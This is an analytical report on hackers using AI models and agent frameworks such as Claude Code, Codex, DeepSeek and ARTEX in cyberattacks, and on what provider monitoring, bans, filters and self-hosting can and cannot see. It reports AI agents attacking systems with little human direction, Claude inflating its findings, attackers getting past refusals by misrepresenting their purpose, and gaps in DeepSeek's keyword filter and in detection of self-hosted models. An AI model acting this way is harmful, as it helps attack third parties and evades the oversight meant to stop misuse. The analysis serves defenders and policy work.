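Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for instance to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. This is why the campaign is called the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

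Claude's percentage of the activity does not measure its share of the responsibility or skill, because an agent can make thousands of small requests while a person makes one decision. The hackers also built the system that directed Claude before the attacks began. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

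Anthropic took ten days to investigate, ban accounts as it identified them, notify affected organisations and work with the authorities. hi-tech.ua's *Chinese hackers carried out the first-ever AI cyber espionage* also reports that blocking the accounts took ten days. Banning the first account immediately would have been faster, but might have alerted the group before investigators had found the others. The ten days began when Anthropic noticed the activity, so they exclude the time the hackers had already been at work.

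Several outside security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised it for lacking indicators of compromise. Without them, other companies could not search their own networks for the group or check Anthropic's account. He also expected existing security software to detect most of the attack, because the hackers had largely relied on widely available tools.

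These are good reasons to doubt the more dramatic descriptions of the campaign, but weaker reasons to doubt that it happened. Anthropic had to make the embarrassing admission that its product had helped a foreign government's hackers, although the story also advertised the product's capabilities. Later events make the account more plausible. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from government services to individuals, and this time it published indicators for several cases. Google's May report independently describes suspected Chinese hackers using agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

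### The cases that outsiders found

Anthropic found the September campaign itself. The two cases involving American models in Bloomberg's August story, which NDTV carried, came from Taiwanese security firms.

TeamT5 found that Slime22, after breaking into a Taiwanese technology company, used Claude Code for lateral movement, or getting from the first computer to others on the same network. This step often turns a minor break-in into a serious one, because the first machine a hacker reaches seldom holds the most valuable data. In both this case and the September campaign, the users got Claude's help by misrepresenting their purpose.

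It is unknown whether Anthropic also detected Slime22. Bloomberg's story does not give a date for the attack or mention a ban. Anthropic could have caught the group under a different name. The Changsha group is unlikely to be Slime22, because Anthropic found that all of the Changsha group's hands-on break-ins were at organisations in China.

If Claude was the model involved, its trained refusals failed to stop the attack. Claude Code also works with other companies' models, but Bloomberg's wording suggests that Slime22 was giving its instructions to Claude itself. Claude's involvement is less clear in the Hong Kong case that Hunt.io discovered. According to SC Media, those attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro for tasks that included reworking exploits and producing fake login pages. If Claude Code was sending its prompts to DeepSeek's model, Anthropic may have had no traffic to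 monitor.

In CyCraft's case, staff at the startup that sold hacking tools obtained an employee's stored messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, during an attack on a Western think tank. They then consulted ChatGPT while building software to decrypt the messages. Bloomberg does not report whether the software worked.

The startup's case would have been hard for OpenAI to spot. The attack itself took place elsewhere, and the startup needed help with a programming problem that forensic investigators and people trying to recover their own messages may also ask about. Slime22, by contrast, needed Claude's help with a series of actions inside another company's network, a pattern that a monitoring system could detect.

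CyCraft learned of this case only because someone had left thousands of the startup's screenshots on a public shared drive. The most recent screenshots were from February. OpenAI may have banned the users between then and August, when Bloomberg published its story, but Bloomberg does not report a ban. CyCraft probably would not have noticed hackers who kept their screenshots private, so there may well be other cases like this one.

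### Which AI tool did the October 2026 campaign use?

In mid-November, news outlets began reporting a much larger campaign. 葉 (2026), in *AI 助長駭客攻擊暴增 美資安巨頭防線告急拒接新客戶*, summarised foreign reports that a group with suspected links to Chinese intelligence had targeted hundreds of organisations since mid-October and broken into several government bodies and companies. The article describes the AI tool only as one originally meant for developers.

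The tool was very probably ARTEX, an agent framework for testing computer systems for weaknesses. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes a campaign with matching dates and a similar number of targets. VAPOR PANDA is CrowdStrike's name for the group.

EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain* (2026) reports that the campaign began on 17 October and ran for 11 days. It targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, and CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the hackers at nine of them. One human operator oversaw agents that worked on several targets at once. CrowdStrike linked the group to China but did not establish a connection to Chinese intelligence, so 葉's description goes further than CrowdStrike's evidence.

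The user has to connect ARTEX to an AI model, and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Kimi among the options. In this campaign the hackers used DeepSeek and a second commercial model, available by subscription, that CrowdStrike could not identify. If the second model came from an American provider, that provider had 11 days to notice an attack on 200 organisations, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did without knowing which model was used.

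The FBI's alert also supports part of what TeamT5 said in August. Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, fairly low cost and lack of observable guardrails on requests presented as security testing. The alert draws on research by other organisations, so it may not be fully independent of the security industry's existing view, but it is based on what attackers had installed and not only on an analyst's impression.

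ARTEX's developer released it in July and withdrew the public code on 8 October, after reports of abuse. VAPOR PANDA's campaign started nine days later. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available, and by early November researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers.

US officials have since connected ARTEX to more serious targets. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that hackers tied to China were most likely behind recent breaches of systems used by the CIA and FBI. The FBI system was its National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use. The hackers also appear to have reached the Agriculture Department. The significance of these breaches was unclear.

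VAPOR PANDA may or may not have been responsible. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Salt Typhoon, which is linked to the Chinese state, so traces of ARTEX on a government server are not enough to identify the hackers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, treats ARTEX as one example of a broader move towards automated attacks.

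### What does monitoring achieve?

Monitoring is often too slow to prevent the damage. The table compares the speed of some attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report with how long hackers kept their access, and with the company's response in 2025.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates go from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Another affiliate collects login tokens covering more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
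| Anthropic investigates the September 2025 campaign and bans the accounts | 10 days |
| ShinyHunters affiliates attack other organisations with one stolen AI key | About 3 weeks |
| A French-speaking activist runs a hacking campaign on stolen AI keys | A month |

A provider that takes ten days to ban a hacker can stop a long espionage campaign partway through, but will usually be too late to stop a theft that takes an afternoon. Even in slower campaigns, hackers can do a lot before the ban. The Changsha group targeted about fifty organisations, and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the well-known state-linked group Midnight Blizzard, copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

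Hackers lose time when they are banned, because they have to obtain new accounts and may lose saved work and instructions. Google reports that hackers now use automated systems to register accounts and replace them as needed. This suggests that bans are frequent enough to be a nuisance, but that each one is less disruptive than it used to be. Hackers with a supply of stolen keys can recover even faster.

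The evidence a provider collects may be more useful than the delay it causes hackers. A security firm investigating a break-in sees what happened to one victim, while the provider's records can show the hackers' plans, tools and next targets. Anthropic used such records to identify more than 20 organisations in the Russian group's operations, including some that the hackers were only planning to attack or studying from outside. A warning at that stage can prevent a break-in, even though the monitoring came too late for earlier victims.

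Persistent users can eventually lose access, at least until they find another way to get it. But a ban applies only at the company that issues it. OpenAI banned the hacker in Unit 42's investigation, for example, but could not control that person's use of DeepSeek.

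## Why do monitoring and bans not reach a model run on the hacker's own computers?

A provider's ban works when a hacker needs the provider's computers to run the model. Someone who has downloaded DeepSeek's weights and has hardware that can run them needs nothing more from DeepSeek, so the company's server-side controls no longer affect their use of the model.

### What each control depends on

Identity checks depend on an account. DeepSeek's API customers top up a balance, and the company deducts the price of each request, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek therefore has a payment trail and a record of each customer's total use. It also limits each customer to 500 V4-Pro requests at once. But anyone can download the weights, so DeepSeek does not learn who has them. On a private server, only the speed of the hardware limits how much a person can do.

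DeepSeek's "safety checks" can screen a prompt only if it reaches DeepSeek's servers. People who self-host usually run the model with free programs such as vLLM or SGLang, which load the weights, take in prompts and return answers without using DeepSeek's servers. A hospital can add its own filter, and probably should if patients will use the model. Hackers could add one too, but it would screen only their own prompts.

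Log review depends on someone other than the user keeping and reading records. Self-hosting software can also write logs, and hackers are sometimes careless with them. Hunt.io found the operators' own logs on the Hong Kong servers. But until an outsider finds the machine, only the hackers can read what is on it.

A ban works only if the provider can refuse the user's next request. DeepSeek can also withdraw or replace whole models on its API without its customers' agreement. On 10 September it retired V4-Flash from the API and began sending requests for it to the new V4.1-Flash, as DeepSeek (2026) announced that day. It planned to redirect V4-Pro requests in the same way four days later, but dropped the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Neither decision affected downloaded copies, which never have to contact DeepSeek.

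### One request, followed twice

DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for the October version of V4.1-Flash includes a sample request that asks the model to continue a story from the words "Once upon a time". A user can send much the same request to DeepSeek's API or to a private copy of the model, and the main difference is the address it goes to.

When a user requests a story through DeepSeek's API, the user's program attaches a key that identifies the account, encrypts the request and sends it over the internet. The user's internet provider can see the connection to DeepSeek but can't read the request. DeepSeek's server checks the key and the account balance, runs the model and any filters, returns the story and deducts a tiny sum from the balance.

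DeepSeek can also record information about a user's device. *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* (Uren, 2025) quotes the privacy policy of the time, under which the company collected users' device model, operating system, internet address, system language and "keystroke patterns or rhythms". Uren thought this was roughly in line with American AI companies' terms.

The sample code on Hugging Face is for a self-hosted copy, so it sends requests to "localhost", which refers to the computer itself. One program on the machine sends the prompt to another, which generates the story and sends it back. This works the same way without an internet connection.

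| Record | Who holds it if the user calls DeepSeek's API | Who holds it if the user self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | DeepSeek and the payment company | Nobody |
| Time and internet address of the request | DeepSeek | Nobody |
| The prompt and the story | DeepSeek, for as long as it keeps them | The user, if they save them |
| Number of tokens | DeepSeek, for billing | The user, if they save it |
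| Connection to DeepSeek | The user's internet provider | Nobody |
| Original download of the weights | No download | Possibly the website that supplied them |

The table assumes that users own the machine. If they rent it, the cloud company has their account and payment details as well.

The download record is weak evidence. At most, it links an internet address to a popular file that thousands of people have downloaded for ordinary reasons. A hacker can also get the weights from a colleague, and then the website has no record of the hacker.

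### What stays with the downloaded model

A self-hosted model keeps its trained refusals unless someone alters its weights to weaken them. How much the refusals hinder a hacker who leaves the weights alone depends on how often the model refuses, which researchers have measured separately.

The licence also still applies to a downloaded model, but it does little to prevent misuse. The model card for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) lists the platform's terms of service as the acceptable use policy for the API, but only the MIT License for the downloaded weights. The MIT License does not prohibit hacking or any other use. Someone who uses V4 to break into a company is committing a crime in most countries, but probably isn't violating DeepSeek's licence.

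DeepSeek could attach stricter terms to later models, as its December policy may imply. To enforce them, it would have to learn that a particular group was running the model, identify its members, and sue them in a court with jurisdiction over them. Each step is hard against a state-linked group. Licence terms work much better on companies with a registered address and something to lose, such as those that host DeepSeek's models for others.

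### Why can't DeepSeek take a model back?

DeepSeek has little control over a model after releasing it. On 10 October, a month after DeepSeek removed V4-Flash from its own API, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 29 providers offering the July version. Those companies have the weights and a licence to use them commercially, so they can keep offering the model as long as customers pay for it.

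Copies also spread in altered forms. DeepSeek (2026) released the October version of V4.1-Flash on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar site. Unsloth, another company, converted the same weights into *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-GGUF* for use with llama.cpp, a program that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. If DeepSeek deleted its two pages, Unsloth's copy would still be there. Hugging Face could delete that copy too, but no one could delete the copies on private disks. The MIT License also has no clause letting DeepSeek withdraw its permission.

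Releasing a safer version later doesn't solve this problem either, because downloaded weights stay the same until the user replaces them. If DeepSeek trained much stronger refusals into its next model, a hacker could keep using the old one.

Hackers do have a reason to switch to newer models, because they are better at the work. On DeepSeek's own figures, which Yotta Labs reproduces, V4-Flash scored 76.7 and V4.1-Flash scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well models handle real software vulnerabilities. A hacker who stays with an old copy gives up some ability, and more with each new release, so DeepSeek's decisions about future models still matter even though it can't undo past ones. But a hacker can keep both versions, and the old one remains as capable as it was when it was released.

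### How much hardware does a copy need?

The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the GPUs, the specialised chips that do the computing. The amount is roughly

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

V4-Pro is DeepSeek's current large model. Its model card on Hugging Face, from DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte and most of the rest in one byte, so the total lies between 800 and 1,600 GB. The actual files come to about 960 GB, according to Yotta Labs (2026), or about 0.6 bytes per parameter. (The card for the August version gives 1.7 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes, which barely changes the result.)

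V4.1-Flash, the current small model, has 552 billion parameters at about one byte each, so it needs roughly 550 GB of memory. Yotta Labs lists the download at about 510 GB. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro but takes up more than half as much memory.

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. V4.1-Flash uses only 890 bytes per token, so even a million tokens take less than 1 GB. The weights account for nearly all the memory a single user needs.

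Neither model fits on a single GPU. Lambda, a GPU rental company, says V4-Pro needs an HGX B200, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Yotta Labs considers eight chips the practical minimum for V4.1-Flash. Eight of the older H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which should be enough but leaves little to spare.

The retired V4-Flash is much easier to run. It has 284 billion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, and Lambda lists its size as about 146 GB. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *DeepSeek v4 Flash (Aiden Recipe from Reddit)*, a user describes running it on two DGX Sparks, small desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. A hacker with a similar setup would not need a cloud company or a data centre, which makes V4-Flash the easiest of the three models to use in complete privacy.

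### When is self-hosting cheaper than the API?

A server costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, while DeepSeek charges only for the tokens a customer uses. Self-hosting therefore becomes cheaper only above a certain volume:

break-even tokens per day = daily rent ÷ API price per token.

Both numbers on the right require assumptions. The price depends on the mix of input and output, because output costs more. The comparison below uses eight tokens of input for every token of output, the mix in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, a set of speed tests. It uses DeepSeek's off-peak prices and assumes that none of the input is still stored from an earlier request. For V4-Pro, a million tokens then cost

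(8 × $0.66 + 1 × $1.98) ÷ 9 = about $0.81.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent for a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. H100s are much cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

| | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
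|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Memory for weights | About 960 GB | About 550 GB |
| Server | Eight B200s | Eight H100s |
| Rent per day | About $1,830 | About $530 |
| DeepSeek's price per million tokens | About $0.81 | $0.20 |
| Break-even volume per day | About 2.3 billion tokens | About 2.6 billion tokens |

A hypothetical hacking team that used 20 million tokens a day would pay DeepSeek about $4 a day for V4.1-Flash, while renting the server would cost $530 a day. Even at a billion tokens a day, the API would cost less than half as much as the server.

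At the late-November rent, self-hosting V4-Pro would cost more than paying DeepSeek for the same tokens, even with the server running at full capacity. In SemiAnalysis' tests, each B200 processed 1,599 tokens a second while giving each user a comfortable speed. At that rate, a server with eight B200s could process about 1.1 billion tokens a day, half the break-even volume. It would fall just short of breaking even, even if DeepSeek charged its doubled peak price around the clock.

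This result depends heavily on the rent. SemiAnalysis' calculation uses between $1.73 and $2.60 an hour for each B200, far below the EconoTimes figure. At $2.60, the break-even volume drops to about 620 million tokens a day, which the server could process. With this mix of input and output, a fully occupied server is cheaper than DeepSeek's off-peak price only if each B200 costs less than about $4.65 an hour.

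The break-even volume for V4.1-Flash, 2.6 billion tokens a day, may be more than eight H100s can process, since they would have to handle about 30,000 tokens every second without a break. Most of an agent's input also usually qualifies for DeepSeek's lowest price. If 90% of it did, a million tokens would cost about 8 cents, and the break-even volume would rise to 6.4 billion a day. A self-hosted model can also reuse earlier work, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the server's rent.

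The cost is different for a group that already has suitable hardware or can use a government institute's. It would pay for electricity and maintenance, and might have spare capacity anyway. Other hackers who self-host a current model pay much more than they would for the API in exchange for privacy. The API is therefore the natural choice for anyone who does not expect DeepSeek to report them or cut them off. Whether the known hackers self-hosted or used the API can only be settled case by case.

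### What can a cloud company see?

If a hacker rents the server, the cloud company knows who pays and can see how much data goes in and out, and usually which addresses the server contacts. It does not ordinarily see the prompts.

Unlike DeepSeek, however, the cloud company can switch the machine off. Large cloud companies' terms generally forbid customers to attack other people's systems and allow the company to suspend those who do. The company often learns of an attack when a victim complains about traffic from one of its addresses. This works well against the machine that carried out the attack, but the hacker may be running the model on another machine, perhaps with a different company, which the complaint wouldn't identify.

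A customer who rents eight B200s at $1,830 a day is more conspicuous than one who spends $4 on an API. But a large bill is weak evidence of misuse by itself, because many startups and university groups rent the same servers.

### What do third-party hosts promise?

Many people who use DeepSeek's models outside its own service pay a third-party host by the token instead of owning or renting a server. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists eight such hosts for the current small model, including Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Novita AI. Some charge less than DeepSeek. During DeepSeek's peak hours, DeepInfra's promotional price was $0.14 per million tokens of new input and $0.42 per million of output, compared with $0.30 and $1.20 from DeepSeek.

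Hackers can cheaply keep their prompts away from DeepSeek by using a copy of the model hosted by another company. That company can still apply every control that self-hosting removes, including monitoring and bans, but it has to build or buy them itself.

Companies that host open models set rules for their users. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the documentation for a trial service that runs V4-Pro, applies Nvidia's trial terms and Open Model Agreement to users and also mentions the MIT License. Someone who uses Nvidia's copy therefore accepts more conditions than someone who downloads the same weights. Such terms typically let a host cut off customers who break the law, but they rarely require the host to look for them.

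Hosts often promise not to store prompts, or to delete them quickly, because business customers do not want their documents on another company's disks. A host that keeps this promise can still filter each request as it arrives, but it cannot monitor for patterns across a month of traffic.

Hosts also have less reason to investigate than Anthropic or OpenAI do. They did not make the model, their names seldom appear in reports about it, and they compete on price with dozens of companies selling the same service. Investigators who read Chinese and Russian would be expensive for a small host. A hacker banned by one of the 29 providers of V4-Flash can also try the others.

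Gateway services give customers one account and pass their requests on to various hosts. The gateway knows who the customer is, but the host that runs the model may see only a request from the gateway. Investigators might then need records from both companies, possibly in different countries, to connect a prompt with a person.

### What do investigators lose?

Provider logs can connect break-ins that seem unrelated. If one account asks about a bank's network on Monday and a ministry's on Thursday, the provider can tell that the same people are probably behind both break-ins. Without the logs, analysts have to compare the tools and habits in each case, which is difficult when groups share tools. They also lose early warnings like those that Anthropic's records of the Russian espionage group made possible.

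In February 2025, Google had just reported that more than 20 China-backed groups used Gemini. Uren expected capable Chinese models to reduce what Google's analysts could see of Chinese hackers. Every request those groups sent to Gemini gave Google information about them. A group that moves to DeepSeek stops giving Google that information, whether or not it runs the model on its own computers.

Lee summarises a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that was investigated by Dream, an Israeli security firm. Over four days, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could describe the agents' work in detail but could not determine which model they used, so investigators would not know which company to ask for logs. If the hackers ran the model on their own computers, which is unknown, no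 AI company would have logs of the attack.

Attribution does not depend on AI logs, however. Lee also writes that on 26 August the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a traffic relay. A contractor group had run the operation from 2018 until June 2026 for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Hackers still need servers, domains and suppliers, which investigators can trace. A self-hosted model may even help investigators if they seize the machine, because one disk could hold every prompt the group saved.

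Self-hosting makes the biggest difference to an investigator in Taipei or Washington when the hacker would otherwise have used Claude, ChatGPT or a copy of DeepSeek on an American host, because a US court can order those companies to hand over whatever records they have kept. If a state-linked group used DeepSeek's own API, the logs would probably be in China, and the investigator would have little chance of reading them. China's National Intelligence Law, which Uren quotes, requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work and to protect its secrets. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products.

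## Did the hackers run DeepSeek themselves or use its online service?

Whether DeepSeek should have stopped a hacker depends on whose computers ran the model. If state-linked groups self-host it, no provider can see what they are doing. If they use DeepSeek's online service, the company receives every prompt, and the gap in misuse controls is in how it handles them.

Public accounts of TeamT5's cases do not establish whether the hackers ran DeepSeek themselves or used its online service. The researchers told Bloomberg that hackers like being able to customise DeepSeek, which might suggest downloaded weights, but people can also customise a hosted model with standing instructions. TeamT5 may well know the answer, because the firm says it has hackers' scripts, and a script that sends prompts to a model needs an address to send them to. That address would usually show whether the requests went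 to DeepSeek, another host or a private server, but Bloomberg does not report it.

One other hacker clearly used DeepSeek's online service. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking person who sent requests directly to DeepSeek's API.

### The hacker in Zhuhai

The hacker works from Zhuhai, in southern China, under the names knaithe and KnYuan. They describe themselves as a binary security researcher, someone who looks for flaws in finished programs rather than in source code. They maintain a tool called 1DayNews on the code-sharing site GitHub. It collects announcements of serious software flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and sends alerts through the messaging app Telegram.

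Unit 42's researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that they believed the hacker was independent of any state-supported organisation. We therefore can't infer from this case how the state-linked groups TeamT5 describes access DeepSeek, even though it is the most fully documented public case of the model's use in hacking.

The hacker connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and sent tasks to Hermes through Telegram. Hermes ran on the hacker's server and passed each task to DeepSeek's API. The model replied with a command, Hermes carried it out and sent back the result, and the model chose the next command. DeepSeek's computers handled only text, while the connections to other people's systems came from the hacker's side.

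According to Unit 42, the Hermes framework has no built-in safety layer to stop dangerous commands, so any refusal had to come from DeepSeek's model or from filters on its servers. Hermes also came with a tool for bypassing models' refusals. Unit 42 lists the tool as available to the hacker but does not report whether they used it on DeepSeek. That makes DeepSeek's guardrails harder to judge, because a model that helps when simply asked has weaker controls than one that helps only after someone bypasses its refusals.

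### What did the AI do by itself?

Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from 7 May 2026. It found no instructions from the hacker after the initial task.

The agent first targeted a product with a recently published critical flaw. It downloaded publicly available attack code and found 84 installations of the product. Only one appeared vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The model then rated the product a poor target, compared how widely ten families of software were used, and switched to a popular program for automating office tasks.

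A search listed 25,209 exposed installations of that program in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions on roughly 40, and found three that were vulnerable. Its attacks on those three also failed, because the pages it needed required a login. It then scanned more than 50 other installations in China without finding a way in, and the recovered log ends there.

The hacker had more success by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The hacker also spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body, more carefully than the agent had worked. In total, the hacker tried to exploit over 460 targets, counting both automated and manual attempts. Unit 42 may not have found every successful breach, because the hacker had deleted a list of machines from another batch of attacks.

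Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems high for a session that checked about 40 machines closely, since a skilled person with ordinary scanning software would not need weeks to do the same. Unit 42 is more persuasive in its other main claim, that the agent took sensible steps without help and only the targets' settings stopped it, so the same session might have succeeded against less careful organisations.

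### How did Unit 42 find out?

In response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server so that someone could download files from the hacker's machine. It exposed the operation by sharing the hacker's whole home directory instead of a separate folder, which let anyone who found the server read everything in it.

The files included the AI tools' settings, API keys, attack scripts, target lists and session logs, so Unit 42 could see how each tool connected to its model. The settings pointed the tools to DeepSeek's own API address, which is direct evidence that the hackers used its online service.

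The hacker had been fairly careful in other ways, such as emptying folders of attack code after use. An experienced person might not have shared the wrong directory. Unit 42 sees such mistakes as a new risk for hackers who let an agent act unsupervised.

### Did Claude and Codex refuse the same tasks?

Unit 42's report does not support Perez Izquierdo's claim that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, refused similar tasks under the same parameters. Unit 42 reconstructed what one person had done with several tools rather than testing the tools under the same parameters, and that person had not given them the same work.

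| Tool | Route | What Unit 42 found | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek with Hermes Agent | DeepSeek's own API | Carried out the automated attack attempts | None reported |
| Codex | Through an intermediary | Had access to folders of attack code, but the chat logs are missing | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Claude Code | Through an intermediary | Ten entries, mostly connection and model checks | None reported |
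| Qwen Code | The provider's own API | Two sessions | None reported |

The hacker barely used Claude Code. Its history has ten entries across three sessions, in which the hacker checked which model was connected, tested the connection and asked it once to install software. Unit 42 also mentions checks on the intermediary service. The recovered history contains no request for help with an attack, so Claude had no such request to refuse.

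The evidence on Codex is less complete because Unit 42 recovered no chat logs. The hacker gave Codex full access to folders where they developed attack code, but Unit 42 cannot confirm what it did there. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Codex may have helped write code for the manual breaches, or the hacker may have set it up and got little from it.

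OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes is linked to the campaign. This is one of the few public cases in which outsiders investigated a hacker and then learned that a provider had already issued a ban.

The confirmation is limited because Unit 42 does not report how many requests OpenAI refused or whether its model answered others. A person developing attack code asks for plenty of ordinary programming help, which OpenAI's policies allow. The link to the hacker is also only OpenAI's belief, and the intermediary may have made it harder to establish.

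Other summaries got the contrast wrong in different ways. The AI-generated entry in OECD's incident database says that "Western AI platforms" in general refused, although only OpenAI confirmed any refusals. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, states that the hacker used neither Claude Code nor Codex for attacks. That is consistent with the Claude Code history, but the evidence on Codex does not establish it.

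### Why did this hacker choose DeepSeek?

Unit 42 thinks that Western providers' controls "likely" limited what the hacker could do with those providers' models and "likely" led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. Unit 42 infers this from the files and from OpenAI's account, and does not cite any message in which the hacker explained the choice.

OpenAI's refusals support the inference, since they must have hindered whoever held the account. But Unit 42 does not give the date of the ban, which may have come after the 7 May session. If it did, the refusals could have influenced the hacker's choice of DeepSeek for that session, but the ban could not have.

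The hacker also had simpler reasons to prefer DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic are closed to mainland China, so a person in Zhuhai has to go through an intermediary, which adds expense and might fail at any time. DeepSeek sells access directly and cheaply, and the hacker already used it for 1DayNews. These reasons would apply even if all three companies had the same controls.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was more permissive than the four other Chinese models the hacker had set up, which were Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Unit 42 interprets this setup as the hacker trying out different models. It does not report that any of the four refused a request, but it found only two sessions with the tool that connected to them.

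### What could DeepSeek have seen?

In this case, DeepSeek's servers received the requests and generated the answers. An agent usually sends its earlier steps with each new request, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. A single request from late in the May session could therefore have contained much of what came before, including the original task and the scan results.

In one note from the log, the model assessed which flaw looked most promising based on how severe and how widely exploited it was. Professional testers also use models to choose between flaws, but they work on systems whose owners have given permission. A reviewer who read the session would probably have noticed that the agent started with a flaw and then looked for strangers' machines to try it on.

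DeepSeek also had a reason to care about this user, whose automated attacks were aimed indiscriminately at systems in China, where the company is based. It seems more likely that nobody at DeepSeek noticed than that the company knowingly allowed the attacks, because even a willingness to let Chinese hackers attack foreign targets would not explain letting someone attack Chinese ones.

Unit 42 does not report that DeepSeek blocked a request or closed the hacker's account, nor does it report asking DeepSeek about either. OpenAI's ban became public only because OpenAI told Unit 42 about it. DeepSeek could have banned the same person after the recovered session without anyone outside the company knowing. But the agent got through a long series of attack steps on 7 May, so any control on the API was too weak or too slow to stop that session.

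### Which controls does DeepSeek's service have?

DeepSeek's terms of use, last updated on 27 March 2026, forbid using the service for illegal purposes or to produce instructions for a crime (DeepSeek, 2026). They also prohibit network intrusion and unauthorised scanning for vulnerabilities. To meet its legal obligations, the company may review what users do by technical means, including risk filters and databases of illegal content. It may suspend or close an account, stop the user from registering again, and report suspected crimes to the authorities.

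The API that the hacker used has separate terms, dated 20 January 2025. In them, DeepSeek (2025) describes the API as a "neutral" basic technology and makes developers responsible for managing their own users and setting up monitoring to prevent misuse. This arrangement makes sense for a company that builds a customer service chatbot, but not for the hacker in Zhuhai, who was both the developer and the only user, and so was responsible for monitoring themselves.

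DeepSeek's API terms allow it to close accounts without notice and to announce such measures publicly, so nothing in its own terms prevents it from publishing bans the way OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The safety section of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its R1 reasoning model, gives the fullest technical description of a DeepSeek filter. After each exchange, DeepSeek's system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a set of 11 safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system may then retract the conversation. One standard prohibits advice on cybercrime, including hacking and information theft. Another prohibits helping to plan attacks on specific real-world organisations.

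Checking keywords first reduces computation because V3 processes only a small part of the traffic. But a request that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3, and many attack steps look routine enough to avoid them. The system checks each exchange as it happens, and the paper does not describe a way to detect a pattern across a month of requests or to act against the account behind them.

Retracting an answer works reasonably well on a chat website, where the text can disappear from the user's screen. It would be less useful against an agent, which may run a command before the filter rejects it. The paper describes the filter as part of DeepSeek's "official" services but does not specify whether those include the API. DeepSeek may have replaced the filter since early 2025.

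In November 2026, six months after the May session, DeepSeek released "safety checks" for API customers, which are apparently optional for private tools. The company presented them as part of bringing the app's full experience to the API. This suggests that API users previously faced fewer filters than app users, though DeepSeek does not say so.

Identity checks are harder to assess because they may differ between countries and have changed over time. An older DeepSeek user agreement required people to register under their real names. Under the current English-language terms, users register with an email address or an account from another company and are asked to give accurate information, but the terms do not mention an identity document. Someone may be able to pass such a check with a false name and a new email address.

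DeepSeek has other ways to recognise a returning user. The privacy policy quoted by Stanford CRFM lets it collect prompts, chat history and telephone numbers. DeepSeek also assigns IDs to devices and users, which it uses to connect a person's activity on different devices. An API customer who sends requests from a rented server reveals less than someone who uses the phone app, but still has to pay. If DeepSeek wanted to find a banned hacker's other accounts, it would have some of the same clues that OpenAI's investigators use.

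### What do Chinese rules require?

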